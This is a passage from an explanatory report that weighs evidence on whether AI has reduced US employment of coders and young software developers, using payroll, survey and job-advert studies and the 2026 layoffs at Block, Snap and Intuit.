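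In the bank example, the method counts the staff of new branches as industry growth, even where cash machines made those branches affordable. Likewise, if AI makes software cheaper and software companies expand as a result, the extra jobs do not reduce the estimated shock. The 3 points therefore measure how far companies shifted away from coders, which could be larger than the net loss of coding jobs.

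### Half a million missing jobs and a record number of developers

To estimate the size of the shock, Crane and Soto start with about 5.8 million coders in November 2022 and subtract 3% a year for three years. This leaves about 5.3 million, a difference of roughly 500,000 jobs. They do not claim that AI eliminated these jobs. Many of the people who would have filled them probably found other work, perhaps in management jobs that now involve some coding, and higher productivity may have created jobs elsewhere in the economy. Half a million coders could not all be unemployed, because only 267,000 people were unemployed in all computer and mathematical occupations in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

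The shortfall is compatible with the record 2.5 million software developers that Bessen reports for February 2026, because the number of programmers can reach a record and still be lower than it would have been with faster growth. If the number of coders starts at 5.8 million and grows by 1% a year for three years, it reaches almost 6 million. At 4% a year, it would reach 6.5 million, about half a million more.

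The two sources differ more over which coding occupations grew. Growth of 1% a year would have added fewer than 200,000 coders by early 2026, while Bessen counts over 400,000 more developers. Both figures can be right only if the other coding occupations shrank. The increase in developers was probably smaller, since annual averages suggest about 150,000. In that case, the number of coders in other occupations barely changed.

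Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly. This is reasonable evidence that the occupation has not collapsed. It is little evidence about whether growth has slowed since late 2022, because the comparison includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

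AI companies employ coders too, but not enough to change the totals. Crane and Soto put the combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at under 15,000. Even six times that number would be less than 2% of US coders.

### How well the estimate holds up

The estimate depends a good deal on who counts as a coder. Crane and Soto repeated the analysis with narrower and broader groups:

| Group | Change in yearly growth relative to the prediction | Significant at the 5% level? |
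|---|---|---|
| Half the size | −1.2 points | No |
| A quarter smaller | −2.8 points | Yes |
| Main definition | −3.2 points | Yes |
| A quarter larger | −1.9 points | No |
| Twice the size | −1.8 points | No |

All five estimates are negative, which gives the result some support. But the main definition gives the most negative estimate, and only one of the four alternatives gives a statistically significant one. Crane and Soto reply that they chose their group carefully and would not expect the result to hold under every change to it.

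The first row is the most relevant to software engineers. Judging by the programming ratings, the half-sized group must consist mainly of programmers and developers, and its estimated shock is little more than a third of the headline figure. If Crane and Soto also leave out 2022 and 2023, when the timing of any AI effect is least clear, this group instead does 1.7 points a year better after ChatGPT than before. Removing developers from the main group increases the shock to 4.2 points. These differences are partly noise, but they suggest that developers held up better than other coders. The evidence for a shock to coders in general is therefore stronger than the evidence for a shock to software engineers.

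The timing also makes it harder to attribute the change to AI. On a chart, the gap between actual and predicted employment widens significantly only in mid-2024. That delay is plausible if AI is the cause, since companies needed time to see what the tools could do. But a formal test for sudden changes in the series finds a break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot was available by then, though Crane and Soto doubt that it affected employment that early. They think the test has probably merged the end of the pandemic disruption with a later change. The test also finds a break in October 2017 that nobody can explain, so it may be picking up noise in a small sample.

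The trend in average pay for coders did not change in 2022. If employers wanted fewer coders, pay should have weakened, unless companies mostly stopped hiring juniors, which raises the average. Crane and Soto conclude that the shock reduced the number of coders but not their wages, though they have no measure of pay that adjusts for experience.

A placebo test applied the same analysis to the fifth of workers least exposed to AI. If the economy's reopening after the pandemic had disrupted the method, these workers should also have fallen behind the prediction, but they mostly did not. Their growth relative to the prediction rose by an insignificant 0.3 points, while coders' fell. Excluding 2022 and 2023, they show a slowdown of about 1 point, compared with 4.4 for coders. This makes a general disruption unlikely, but it can't rule out an event that affected only technical staff.

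### Official counts up to late 2026

Crane and Soto's data end in early 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes newer figures by industry, which cover everyone on the payroll and not only engineers:

| Jobs, seasonally adjusted | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1% |
| Data processing, web hosting and related services | 480,700 | 454,800 | −5.4% |
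| Publishing, including software | 903,500 | 880,000 | −2.6% |
| All private employers | 135,018,000 | 135,961,000 | +0.7% |

The computer systems design industry matters most, because it employs about a third of US coders and they make up 45% of its workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* (2026), a yearly series that also includes the self-employed, shows the industry growing from 2.48 million jobs in 2021 to 2.62 million in 2022, then slowly shrinking to 2.58 million in 2025.

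The broader information sector includes film studios and telephone companies as well as software publishers. In November it had 2.74 million jobs, 109,000 fewer than a year earlier and about as many as in 2015, according to the financial blog Wolf Street's reading of the official data in *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). The blog adds that many of the people who left do similar work for employers in other industries.

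CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) also reports that employers in other industries are adding technology workers, and that hiring is well above last year's level. CompTIA sells professional certificates to these workers, so it has an interest in a healthy market, but the pattern matches Crane and Soto's finding that coder employment kept growing outside the coder-heavy industries.

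Counts by occupation are less encouraging than the record for developers suggests. Employment in computer and mathematical occupations, a group that also includes IT support staff and statisticians, fell from 6.72 million in January 2025 to 6.62 million in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Part of that fall may be artificial, because the household survey updates its population estimates every January without revising earlier months. Unemployment in these occupations rose from 3.1% in March 2025 to 3.9% in March 2026, while the rate for all workers rose from 4.2% to 4.3%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 1.1 percentage points to 0.4.

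### Overhiring and the tax change

Pandemic overhiring explains much of the slump in coder-heavy industries. By employers' count, total employment in these industries grew 3.8% a year before the pandemic and 4.7% a year from early 2020 to October 2022, then shrank by 1% a year. Crane and Soto calculate that average growth between 2020 and mid-2025 matched what you would expect from the industries' pre-pandemic growth, so the slump up to that point looks like a return to trend.

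The main argument for a separate shock, though, is that an industry slump should not make coders fall behind their own coworkers. This holds only if companies expand and shrink without changing their mix of staff. If software companies had hired far more engineers than accountants in 2021, they would later have cut back more on engineers, and this correction would look like a new shock in the estimates. Two findings make that less likely. Coder employment had only just returned to its pre-pandemic path by late 2022, so there was no obvious surplus of coders to cut. The estimated shock is also nearly as large outside the coder-heavy industries (3.0 points) as inside them (3.6).

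The size of the industry slump is less certain than Crane and Soto's main estimate suggests, because they predict coder growth from the household survey. In the coder-heavy industries, coder growth slowed by 6.2 points. Employers' figures show total employment growth in roughly the same industries slowing by about 5 points, which would leave little more than 1 point specific to coders. This comparison understates the slowdown specific to coders, since they are a large part of these industries and help to drag down the total. When Crane and Soto include coders in the household survey's industry growth rates, the shock across all industries is 2.2 points instead of 3.2. A range of 2 to 3 points seems a better summary of their results than a single figure.

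Overhiring also explains the slowdown less well as time passes. Crane and Soto warned that if growth stayed sluggish, a return to trend would no longer explain it, and computer systems design has since shrunk further. But long slumps have happened without AI. Wolf Street points out that employment in the information sector fell for about a decade after the dotcom crash of 2000.

The 2022 tax change competes more directly with AI as an explanation because it made engineers more expensive relative to their coworkers. For most companies the extra cost was modest. Suppose a profitable company pays $100 in engineers' salaries, faces the 21% federal tax rate and discounts future money at 5% a year. Spreading the deduction over five years, instead of taking it at once, costs the company about $2.40. A one-off increase of that size might reduce the number of engineers by a few percent, but it could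 hardly slow growth by 3 percentage points a year for three years, a total shortfall of about 9%. The change hurt start-ups with little cash much more, but they employ a small share of engineers.

There is little research on how companies responded to the tax change. Crane and Soto cite Cowx and colleagues, who found that it reduced research spending, and Du and Li, who studied more companies over more years and found no fall in in-house research. Crane and Soto also find it encouraging that the shock appears in industries that rely less on coders, where the tax change should have mattered less. That is only mildly reassuring, because a bank that writes its own software also had to spread the cost.

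The period since July 2025, when Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work, is a better test of the tax explanation. If the tax change had been the main cause of the job losses, employment in computer systems design should have begun to recover. Instead, the industry had 25,600 fewer jobs in October 2026 than a year earlier. AI tools also improved greatly during that year, so the tax change may still have caused some of the earlier losses, even if it can't explain the continuing decline.

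Germany offers another check because US tax law does not apply to its domestic employers. *IT-Arbeitsmarkt November 2026* (Richter, 2026), a recruitment firm's summary of the German market, reports that 101,561 people were registered as looking for IT work that month, the most since 2012. The number who were unemployed fell slightly, and registered vacancies were stable. The job-seeker count includes some people who still have a job, and it can rise because more people have trained for IT work, so it doesn't show whether employment fell. The weak market for IT workers is not limited to the US, but Germany's economy shrank in 2023 and 2024, which could explain the German figures as well as AI could.

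## Young workers in payroll and government records

National counts of coders cover workers of every age, so they can hide a fall among the youngest. Payroll records can show one. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use data from ADP, which runs payroll for US employers with more than 26 million workers between them. They follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They rank occupations by the GPT-4 exposure ratings from Eloundou and colleagues and divide them into fifths:

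| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, other three fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | about +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | about +6% |

The researchers see no widespread job losses from AI, but young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. If their employment had kept pace with that of less exposed workers the same age, it would be at 110% of its November 2022 level. It is at 89%, a shortfall of 19% (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

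Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, which include nursing, home care and warehouse work. If an ageing population raised demand for carers, for example, the gap would widen without any loss of exposed jobs.

ADP also lacks job titles for about 30% of the workers, so the researchers fill the gaps using each person's earlier or later records. Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell 12% with this correction and 8% without it.

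Like the companies that adopted Copilot, employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others.

### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not one series

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 13% fall in the first version of the study, in August 2025, and a 16% fall in November. Both figures came from a different calculation, which adjusts for changes that affect a whole firm in a given month.

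Suppose a software company cuts every team by 10% while a hospital chain expands every team by 10%. Exposed jobs shrink relative to other jobs across the two employers, because more of the exposed jobs are at the software company, even though neither employer has changed its mix of staff. The 19% figure includes this kind of shift, which the earlier figures exclude.

The adjusted estimates are sensitive to changes in data and method. After improving how they assign occupations and exposure scores, the researchers repeated their August 2025 calculation on data to June 2026. The estimated fall in the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (a log point is close to 1% for small changes), which could easily be due to chance. The fall in the second most exposed fifth was 12.8 log points and statistically significant. With looser rules on which firms to include, both falls are significant,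 at 6.8 log points for the most exposed fifth and 11.3 for the second. Under both sets of rules, the second most exposed fifth has the larger fall, which is unexpected if exposure to AI is the cause.

### Young software developers

Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20% below its November 2022 level by mid-2026. The October 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard still shows large declines for this age group, modest declines for the next-youngest group and growth for older developers.

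The pattern extends well beyond software. Young customer service representatives show a similar decline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude all computer occupations, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations narrows only slightly, from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points.

Employment of 22–25-year-olds across all highly exposed occupations fell 3% in the year to July 2026, according to *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly summary by ADP's chief economist, Richardson. It was the 34th consecutive month of year-on-year decline. The fall in the year to June was 4.3%, so a single month is a poor guide to whether the decline is speeding up.

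Pay is harder to interpret. After ChatGPT appeared, base pay grew somewhat faster for the youngest developers than for older ones, but the difference has since narrowed. As with coders in general, the average may have risen because firms mainly stopped hiring lower-paid juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that a smaller supply of young developers could also explain the rise. Their pay data exclude bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of many engineers' pay.

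### Automated tasks and codified knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's data on Claude to measure how much people in each occupation use AI to automate or complement work. They compare occupations one standard deviation apart in automating use, roughly the gap between an average occupation and one in the top sixth. Employment of 22–25-year-olds did about 10 percentage points worse in the occupation with more automating use. The difference was 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for workers over 50.

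AI use that complements workers has no clear relationship with young people's employment. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment growth is about 2 points higher with each additional standard deviation of such use.

This is the researchers' most direct evidence about how AI might cause the decline, because a general slump wouldn't obviously hurt jobs with more automating use more than other jobs. But the labels are imperfect. The group with the most complementing use includes registered nurses and maintenance workers, whose job growth may have little to do with AI helping them, since Claude can't do most of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still get similar results when they drop occupations with little Claude use.

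Their second explanation is that new graduates mostly bring codified knowledge to a job, meaning formal, written knowledge that people can learn from courses, textbooks or manuals. A language model learns from text, so it should be better at replacing this than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to put into words. For example, the rules of a programming language are codified, while a sense of which change will break a bank's old payment system is mostly tacit.

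To test this, the researchers had an OpenAI model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind of knowledge. Among young workers, employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while among older workers it grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

The evidence for tacit knowledge is stronger than the evidence for codified knowledge, because only the tacit result holds after adjusting for how many workers in an occupation have degrees. The instructions to the model also listed programming as an example of a codified skill, so the test was partly based on the assumption that software work is codified.

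### Education, the pandemic and national surveys

The same adjustment for degrees weakens the main finding. These are the estimated gaps in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points:

| Adjustment | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
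| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 (not significant) |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

Even the −9.1 is significant only at the 10% level. Whether to adjust for degrees depends on why young graduates are struggling. If the reason is that AI can reproduce what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the unadjusted gap is the better estimate. If the reason is something else, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted gap is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range.

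The data can't easily separate the effect of AI exposure from that of education, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Splitting occupations by education helps a little. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed. Where more than 70% have degrees, it fell overall and differed little by exposure. Software engineering resembles the second group, so part of the fall in young engineers' employment may reflect a wider problem for young graduates.

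Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those 30 points to the end of the pandemic boom. Relative employment was back to normal by November 2022, but it then fell about another 17 points. That further drop is a good argument that pandemic overhiring isn't the whole explanation, though it doesn't show that AI caused the rest.

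National surveys show a much smaller gap than the ADP payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of households, employment growth among young workers between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points. ADP's customers are larger than typical US firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Some of the young workers missing from the ADP data may have taken jobs at firms outside the sample.

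The disagreement between the survey and the ADP data matters less for software engineers. Many of them work in professional services, information and finance, where the gap in employment of young workers between the most and least exposed occupations is 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the ADP data. The two sources conflict mainly in education, health and public administration. There, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations did 24.5 points better than in the least exposed according to the survey, but 7.4 points worse according to ADP. The Census Bureau's revised immigration estimates, which changed how much weight each survey respondent gets, explain part of this conflict.

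### Government records

Government employment records aren't limited to employers that use ADP. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that link employers to their workers. These records don't include occupations, so Tucker measures exposure for each industry in each state, such as software publishing in Texas. A young receptionist at a software company is therefore treated as equally exposed as a young programmer there.

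Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12%, after statistical adjustment, in the most exposed fifth of these groups during the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It was stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring.

By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but mostly because the workforce had shrunk. If a firm with 100 young workers hires 40 a year, its hiring rate is 40%. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 35 a year, the rate is still about 40%.

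Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Hardly any employer could have handed junior work to AI by early 2023, so managers may have held back on hiring in anticipation, or something else may have changed at about the same time. According to the Stanford lab's dashboard notes, with the broadest adjustments, the declines in exposed occupations become statistically significant only in 2024. The lab thinks earlier declines probably had other causes. Tucker also finds some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

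Atkinson and Yamco use the monthly household survey in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Among workers aged 20 to 24, the share of employment in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Workers of this age are about 9% of the labour force, so even if everyone affected had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points (0.9 × 9%).

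In their survey, the decline in jobs was among young people entering the labour force. The rate at which they went straight into a highly exposed job fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023, which Atkinson and Yamco say is not typical of past business cycles. Young people already in exposed occupations did not lose their jobs more often, and unemployed people who had worked in them found new work about as readily as others.

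The survey behind the unemployment figures classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a computer science graduate who has only ever worked in a café is never counted as an unemployed programmer. Studies of new graduates disagree. *Graduating into Disruption* (Census Bureau, 2026) reports employment 5 points lower among the most exposed, while *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no jump in unemployment in summer 2026.

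### Interest rates and remote work

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) accept that young workers in exposed fields are struggling but reject AI as the cause. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and might benefit from that conclusion. Their main alternative explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Employers short of money often stop hiring before they lay anyone off.

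In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates affect total employment but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged, and it kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell.

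The researchers acknowledge that their adjustment may miss the effect of high interest rates on office work, because their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures industries that produce goods. Tucker's test is more useful here because it covers exposed industries directly. Those industries are not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates. Such changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young employment by mid-2025, or at most 3 percentage points if the relative fall is about 12%.

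Higher interest rates therefore look like a minor cause of the general pattern. They could still be a major cause of the fall among young developers, because technology companies relied heavily on low-interest funding. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the general pattern remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, which also counts against the 2022 tax change as its main cause. But that result can't explain why employers hired fewer developers, because it leaves developers out.

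Remote work is another possible explanation, perhaps because beginners are harder to train from a distance. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) study 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts in four countries. They argue that it is too early to blame AI, because the jobs most exposed to it are often the ones people can do from home. In their data, the link between AI exposure and junior hiring fades once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on ADP data and found that the link grew stronger. The results may differ partly because Lambert and Schindler identify juniors by the seniority of the job, while the ADP analysis uses age.

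A better test is whether young people lose more ground where employers actually use AI, and the evidence on this conflicts. In the US states with the most Claude use per worker, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell about 19%, and it fell least in the states with the least use. But states with heavy Claude use probably also have more technology firms, so a technology slump would have hurt them more anyway. Humlum and Vestergaard have since found the same pattern by age in Denmark as in the United States, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). However, the changes at each firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged staff to use AI. This is one of the stronger reasons to doubt that AI explains most of the decline, although employees may use AI without encouragement.

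### Who will train the next senior engineers?

If companies hire fewer beginners, they may later run short of experienced engineers, whose tacit knowledge comes largely from years on the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite theoretical work on this problem by Ide and by Garicano and Rayo. Junior staff have traditionally justified their cost by doing routine, easily checked work, which AI may now take over.

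Suppose a company pays a junior engineer $90,000 a year. The junior does routine work worth $80,000 and takes up $20,000 of a senior's time, so the company loses $30,000 a year. It accepts the loss because it expects to earn the money back once the junior is skilled. Now suppose an AI agent can do the same routine work for $10,000. The junior's work is then worth only $10,000 to the company, and the yearly loss rises to $100,000.

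The company also can't be sure of earning back what it spends on training, since a competitor can hire the engineer as soon as the training is finished. Each company would therefore rather let others do the training. If they all do this, the industry ends up with too few senior engineers, even though each company acted in its own financial interest.

A shortage of senior engineers would take years to appear. In a hypothetical industry with 1,000 senior engineers, 40 leave each year and are replaced by 40 juniors who have gained five years of experience. If companies halve their intake of juniors, the number of seniors stays at 1,000 for five years, then falls by 20 a year, reaching 900 ten years after the cut. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs began to fall in 2023, so on this timetable the shortage would first become noticeable around 2028.

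The shortage of senior engineers may never come, because AI could reduce the need for them as fast as their supply falls, or help beginners learn in two years what used to take five. A shortage would also raise senior pay and give companies a reason to train beginners again, though with a delay of several years.

There is hardly any direct evidence yet on whether enough experienced workers will be available in 2030. Their employment in exposed occupations is still growing, but that shows only that employers want them. An early sign of a shortfall may be the employment of 26–30-year-olds, which in July 2026 was 2.1% lower than a year earlier in highly exposed jobs but 1.8% higher in the least exposed jobs. Some of the people whom employers did not hire at 23 or 24 would now be in that age group, so the decline may partly reflect those earlier hiring decisions. Employers may also have started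 to hire fewer people in their late twenties, and the published figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

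## Job adverts, layoff notices and what employers say

Job adverts show whom employers are looking for, while payroll records show whom they have already hired. US adverts for software developers have been recovering since early 2025, but payroll records show that employment of the youngest developers was still about 20% below its late-2022 level in mid-2026.

### A partial recovery in software adverts

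The job site Indeed tracks adverts for US software jobs with an index set to 100 in February 2020. *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reported that adverts more than doubled in the boom that peaked in 2022, and found no other field with such a large boom and bust. The index had fallen to 66 by 7 February 2025 and recovered to 72 by 1 May 2026, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*. In June it was still 27.5% below its pre-pandemic level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm.

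Indeed Hiring Lab measures the recovery in software job adverts from 24 February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code. Those adverts have since risen almost 15%, while job adverts overall have fallen 7%. The researchers find the timing striking but acknowledge that it doesn't prove AI caused the rise. Their starting date makes the recovery look larger, because software adverts were still falling that month. Measured from 7 February, the rise is about 10%.

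Congress restored the immediate tax deduction for software development in July 2025, which may also have encouraged employers to advertise software jobs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because software's share of all adverts also rose in most of the other large economies that Indeed Hiring Lab follows, although not in Germany or France.

Other occupations exposed to AI show a similar pattern. The more exposed an occupation was, the more its adverts fell between May 2022 and May 2026, but the more they recovered in the final year. Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, told a conference that demand is now growing fastest in the most exposed sectors (Fortune, 2026). You would expect some of this recovery after any slump, since the occupations that lost the most adverts have the most to regain.

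The recovery has since stalled at technology companies. Rachitsky reports that engineering openings worldwide grew 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, and that openings are now below their March level. Indeed Hiring Lab's figures end in June, so they don't show whether the wider US market has stalled too. Rachitsky is encouraged that openings for tech recruiters are up nearly 300% since mid-2023. But he finds that most of the growth in tech jobs is outside software, so many of those recruiters may not be looking for engineers.

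### Openings for experienced people

A recovery in adverts may not help young developers, because very few software adverts are for entry-level jobs. In the first quarter of 2026, 69.3% of US software adverts were for senior positions and 4.5% for entry-level ones, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Across all occupations, 14% were senior and 46% entry-level. Indeed classifies each advert automatically by its responsibilities and requirements. Entry-level jobs typically require up to one year of experience, mid-level jobs two to four, and senior jobs at least five.

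Software adverts rose by about 14% between May 2025 and May 2026, and senior positions accounted for 71% of the increase. Indeed Hiring Lab describes the recovery as concentrated in senior roles, but those roles already made up about 69% of software adverts before the recovery. It has therefore done little to change the mix of jobs in a market that already had few openings for beginners.

Most of the shift towards senior roles happened earlier, and mid-level roles lost the most share. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of tech adverts rose by 9 percentage points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 and the entry-level share by just over 1. The entry-level drop is still a large loss for beginners, because their share was so small to begin with.

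Adverts with AI in the title account for 37% of the increase in adverts, though many of these are also for senior roles. By April 2026, more than 47% of software adverts mentioned AI, according to Fortune, which interprets this as a boom for developers who are fluent in AI and a harder market for the rest. Most developers now use coding agents at work, so I would not read much into a mention of AI. It might mean that the job is to build AI systems, or only that the team uses an AI assistant.

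Even a job advertised as entry-level may stay unfilled for months or go to someone with more experience than the advert requires.

### A higher bar for juniors

*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) presents evidence that employers also changed what they mean by a junior developer.

The study used the Lightcast database, which gathers nearly all US online job adverts, to compare software adverts from the 12 months before ChatGPT's release with those from the 12 months after. It counted adverts requiring three years of experience or less as junior, and those requiring four or more as senior.

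Adverts for junior roles fell by about 14% relative to those for senior ones. The gap opened almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, with little sign of a trend beforehand. It was larger than in other computer occupations, and mechanical engineers, whose work is less exposed to AI, had no such gap. The fall was concentrated in larger firms and cities.

Westby and colleagues also found that the average experience requirement rose mostly because employers asked for more experience under the same job titles, rather than because they advertised more senior titles. For example, suppose half of all adverts are for "developers" with two years of experience and half are for "lead developers" with six, so the average is four years. If employers start asking developers for three years, the average rises to 4.5 even though the mix of titles is the same. The remaining junior adverts put more weight on problem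 solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on specialist AI skills.

These two findings are connected, because an advert that raises its requirement from three years to four moves from the junior group to the senior one. If each group had 100 adverts and just seven moved, there would be 93 junior and 107 senior adverts, a 13% fall in junior adverts relative to senior ones. Some of the 14% fall may therefore reflect stricter requirements for the same jobs rather than fewer openings, though an applicant with one year of experience would be excluded in either case.

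The definitions also explain why Indeed found such a small fall in the entry-level share. Many of the junior adverts in this study ask for two or three years of experience. Indeed counts those as mid-level, the group in which it found the largest loss.

It is less clear whether AI caused the change. Westby and colleagues cite earlier research showing that employers raise their requirements when jobs are scarce and applicants plentiful, as they were in software after the 2022 boom. The comparison with other computer occupations only partly accounts for this, because software had the most extreme boom and bust. The change also came suspiciously early for AI to be the cause, as did the fall in hiring that Tucker found. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) reports Iscenko and Curto Millet's finding that junior and senior adverts in highly exposed occupations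 fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022.

### Different jobs, or the same jobs with different tasks

Wang and colleagues sampled 9.4 million job adverts from more than 188 million Lightcast adverts covering the whole US economy from January 2021 to June 2025. They used one AI model to extract three to ten tasks from each advert and another to assess whether AI could halve the time each task takes, much as Eloundou and colleagues did for whole occupations. An advert for a senior web developer and consultant scored 0.87 out of 1, and one for a shop assistant scored 0.07.

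Because every advert gets its own score, the researchers can separate two ways in which employers might respond to AI. They might advertise fewer exposed jobs, or they might keep advertising the same jobs but list different tasks. The calculation starts from:

average exposure = sum over kinds of job (share of adverts × average exposure of that kind)

Suppose half of all adverts are for engineers, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for nurses, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.40. Engineers then fall to 40% of adverts, and new tasks reduce their exposure to 0.5, so the average drops to 0.32. The change in the mix alone would have lowered it by 0.04, and the change in tasks alone by 0.05. These add up to 0.09, but the actual drop is 0.08 because the change in tasks applies to a smaller share of adverts.

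In the real data, average exposure fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards. From the third quarter of 2023, the contributions were:

| Adverts | Change in the mix of jobs | Change in tasks | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |

The percentages describe a very small change. If every advert listed ten equally important tasks, a fall of 0.015 would be equivalent to about one advert in seven replacing one task that AI can speed up with one that it can't. The percentages are based on the total size of all movements, up or down, so they are not exact shares of the net fall.

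The change in the mix of jobs advertised is weak evidence about AI, because the end of the technology boom would also have reduced the number of exposed jobs on offer. Among senior adverts, this change began in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The change in the tasks listed is better evidence, because a slump wouldn't obviously alter what employers ask of the same kind of worker. That change is also about as large when the researchers compare adverts only within each industry.

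Even so, some of the apparent change in tasks may reflect a change in the kind of person employers want. Lightcast labels an advert junior or senior only if the wording is clear, so 87% of the sample counts as intermediate. If employers switched from seeking one year of experience to seeking four, many of their adverts would still count as intermediate even though the tasks had changed. Wang and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shift, and they caution that adverts show what employers say they want, which may differ from what recruits end up doing.

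### Block, Snap and Intuit

Layoff announcements often explain why an employer wants fewer people, which job adverts rarely do. In 2026 several software companies named AI as the reason. Narayanan and Kapoor looked into three prominent cases and concluded that they were "AI washing", meaning that the companies blamed AI for cuts they made for other reasons.

Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI allowed "smaller and flatter teams" and pointed to the improvement in models in late 2025. Later reporting found that Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who was offered a 75% pay rise to stay and turned it down, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. Overhiring gives Block a clear reason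 to cut staff, but it doesn't show how many people the company would have kept if Dorsey had expected less from AI.

Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI, which he said generated 65% of the company's new code. The layoffs followed an activist investor's campaign for lower costs, and Snap has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. Narayanan and Kapoor add that 150 of the cuts were across various roles in the augmented reality division, whereas AI should have affected programmers throughout the company. Their point is fair for those 150 jobs but doesn't explain the other 850 or so.

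Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the press connected the two. The chief executive replied that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the cuts targeted management layers and jobs that mostly involved coordination. Outsiders can't easily check that denial, but the case shows that journalists can attribute layoffs to AI even when the employer doesn't.

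Narayanan and Kapoor say they found the same pattern in every story of AI-driven software layoffs they examined, but they don't say how many they examined. Their evidence shows that these companies had other motives, but it doesn't rule out that AI played a part.

### Counting the reasons employers give

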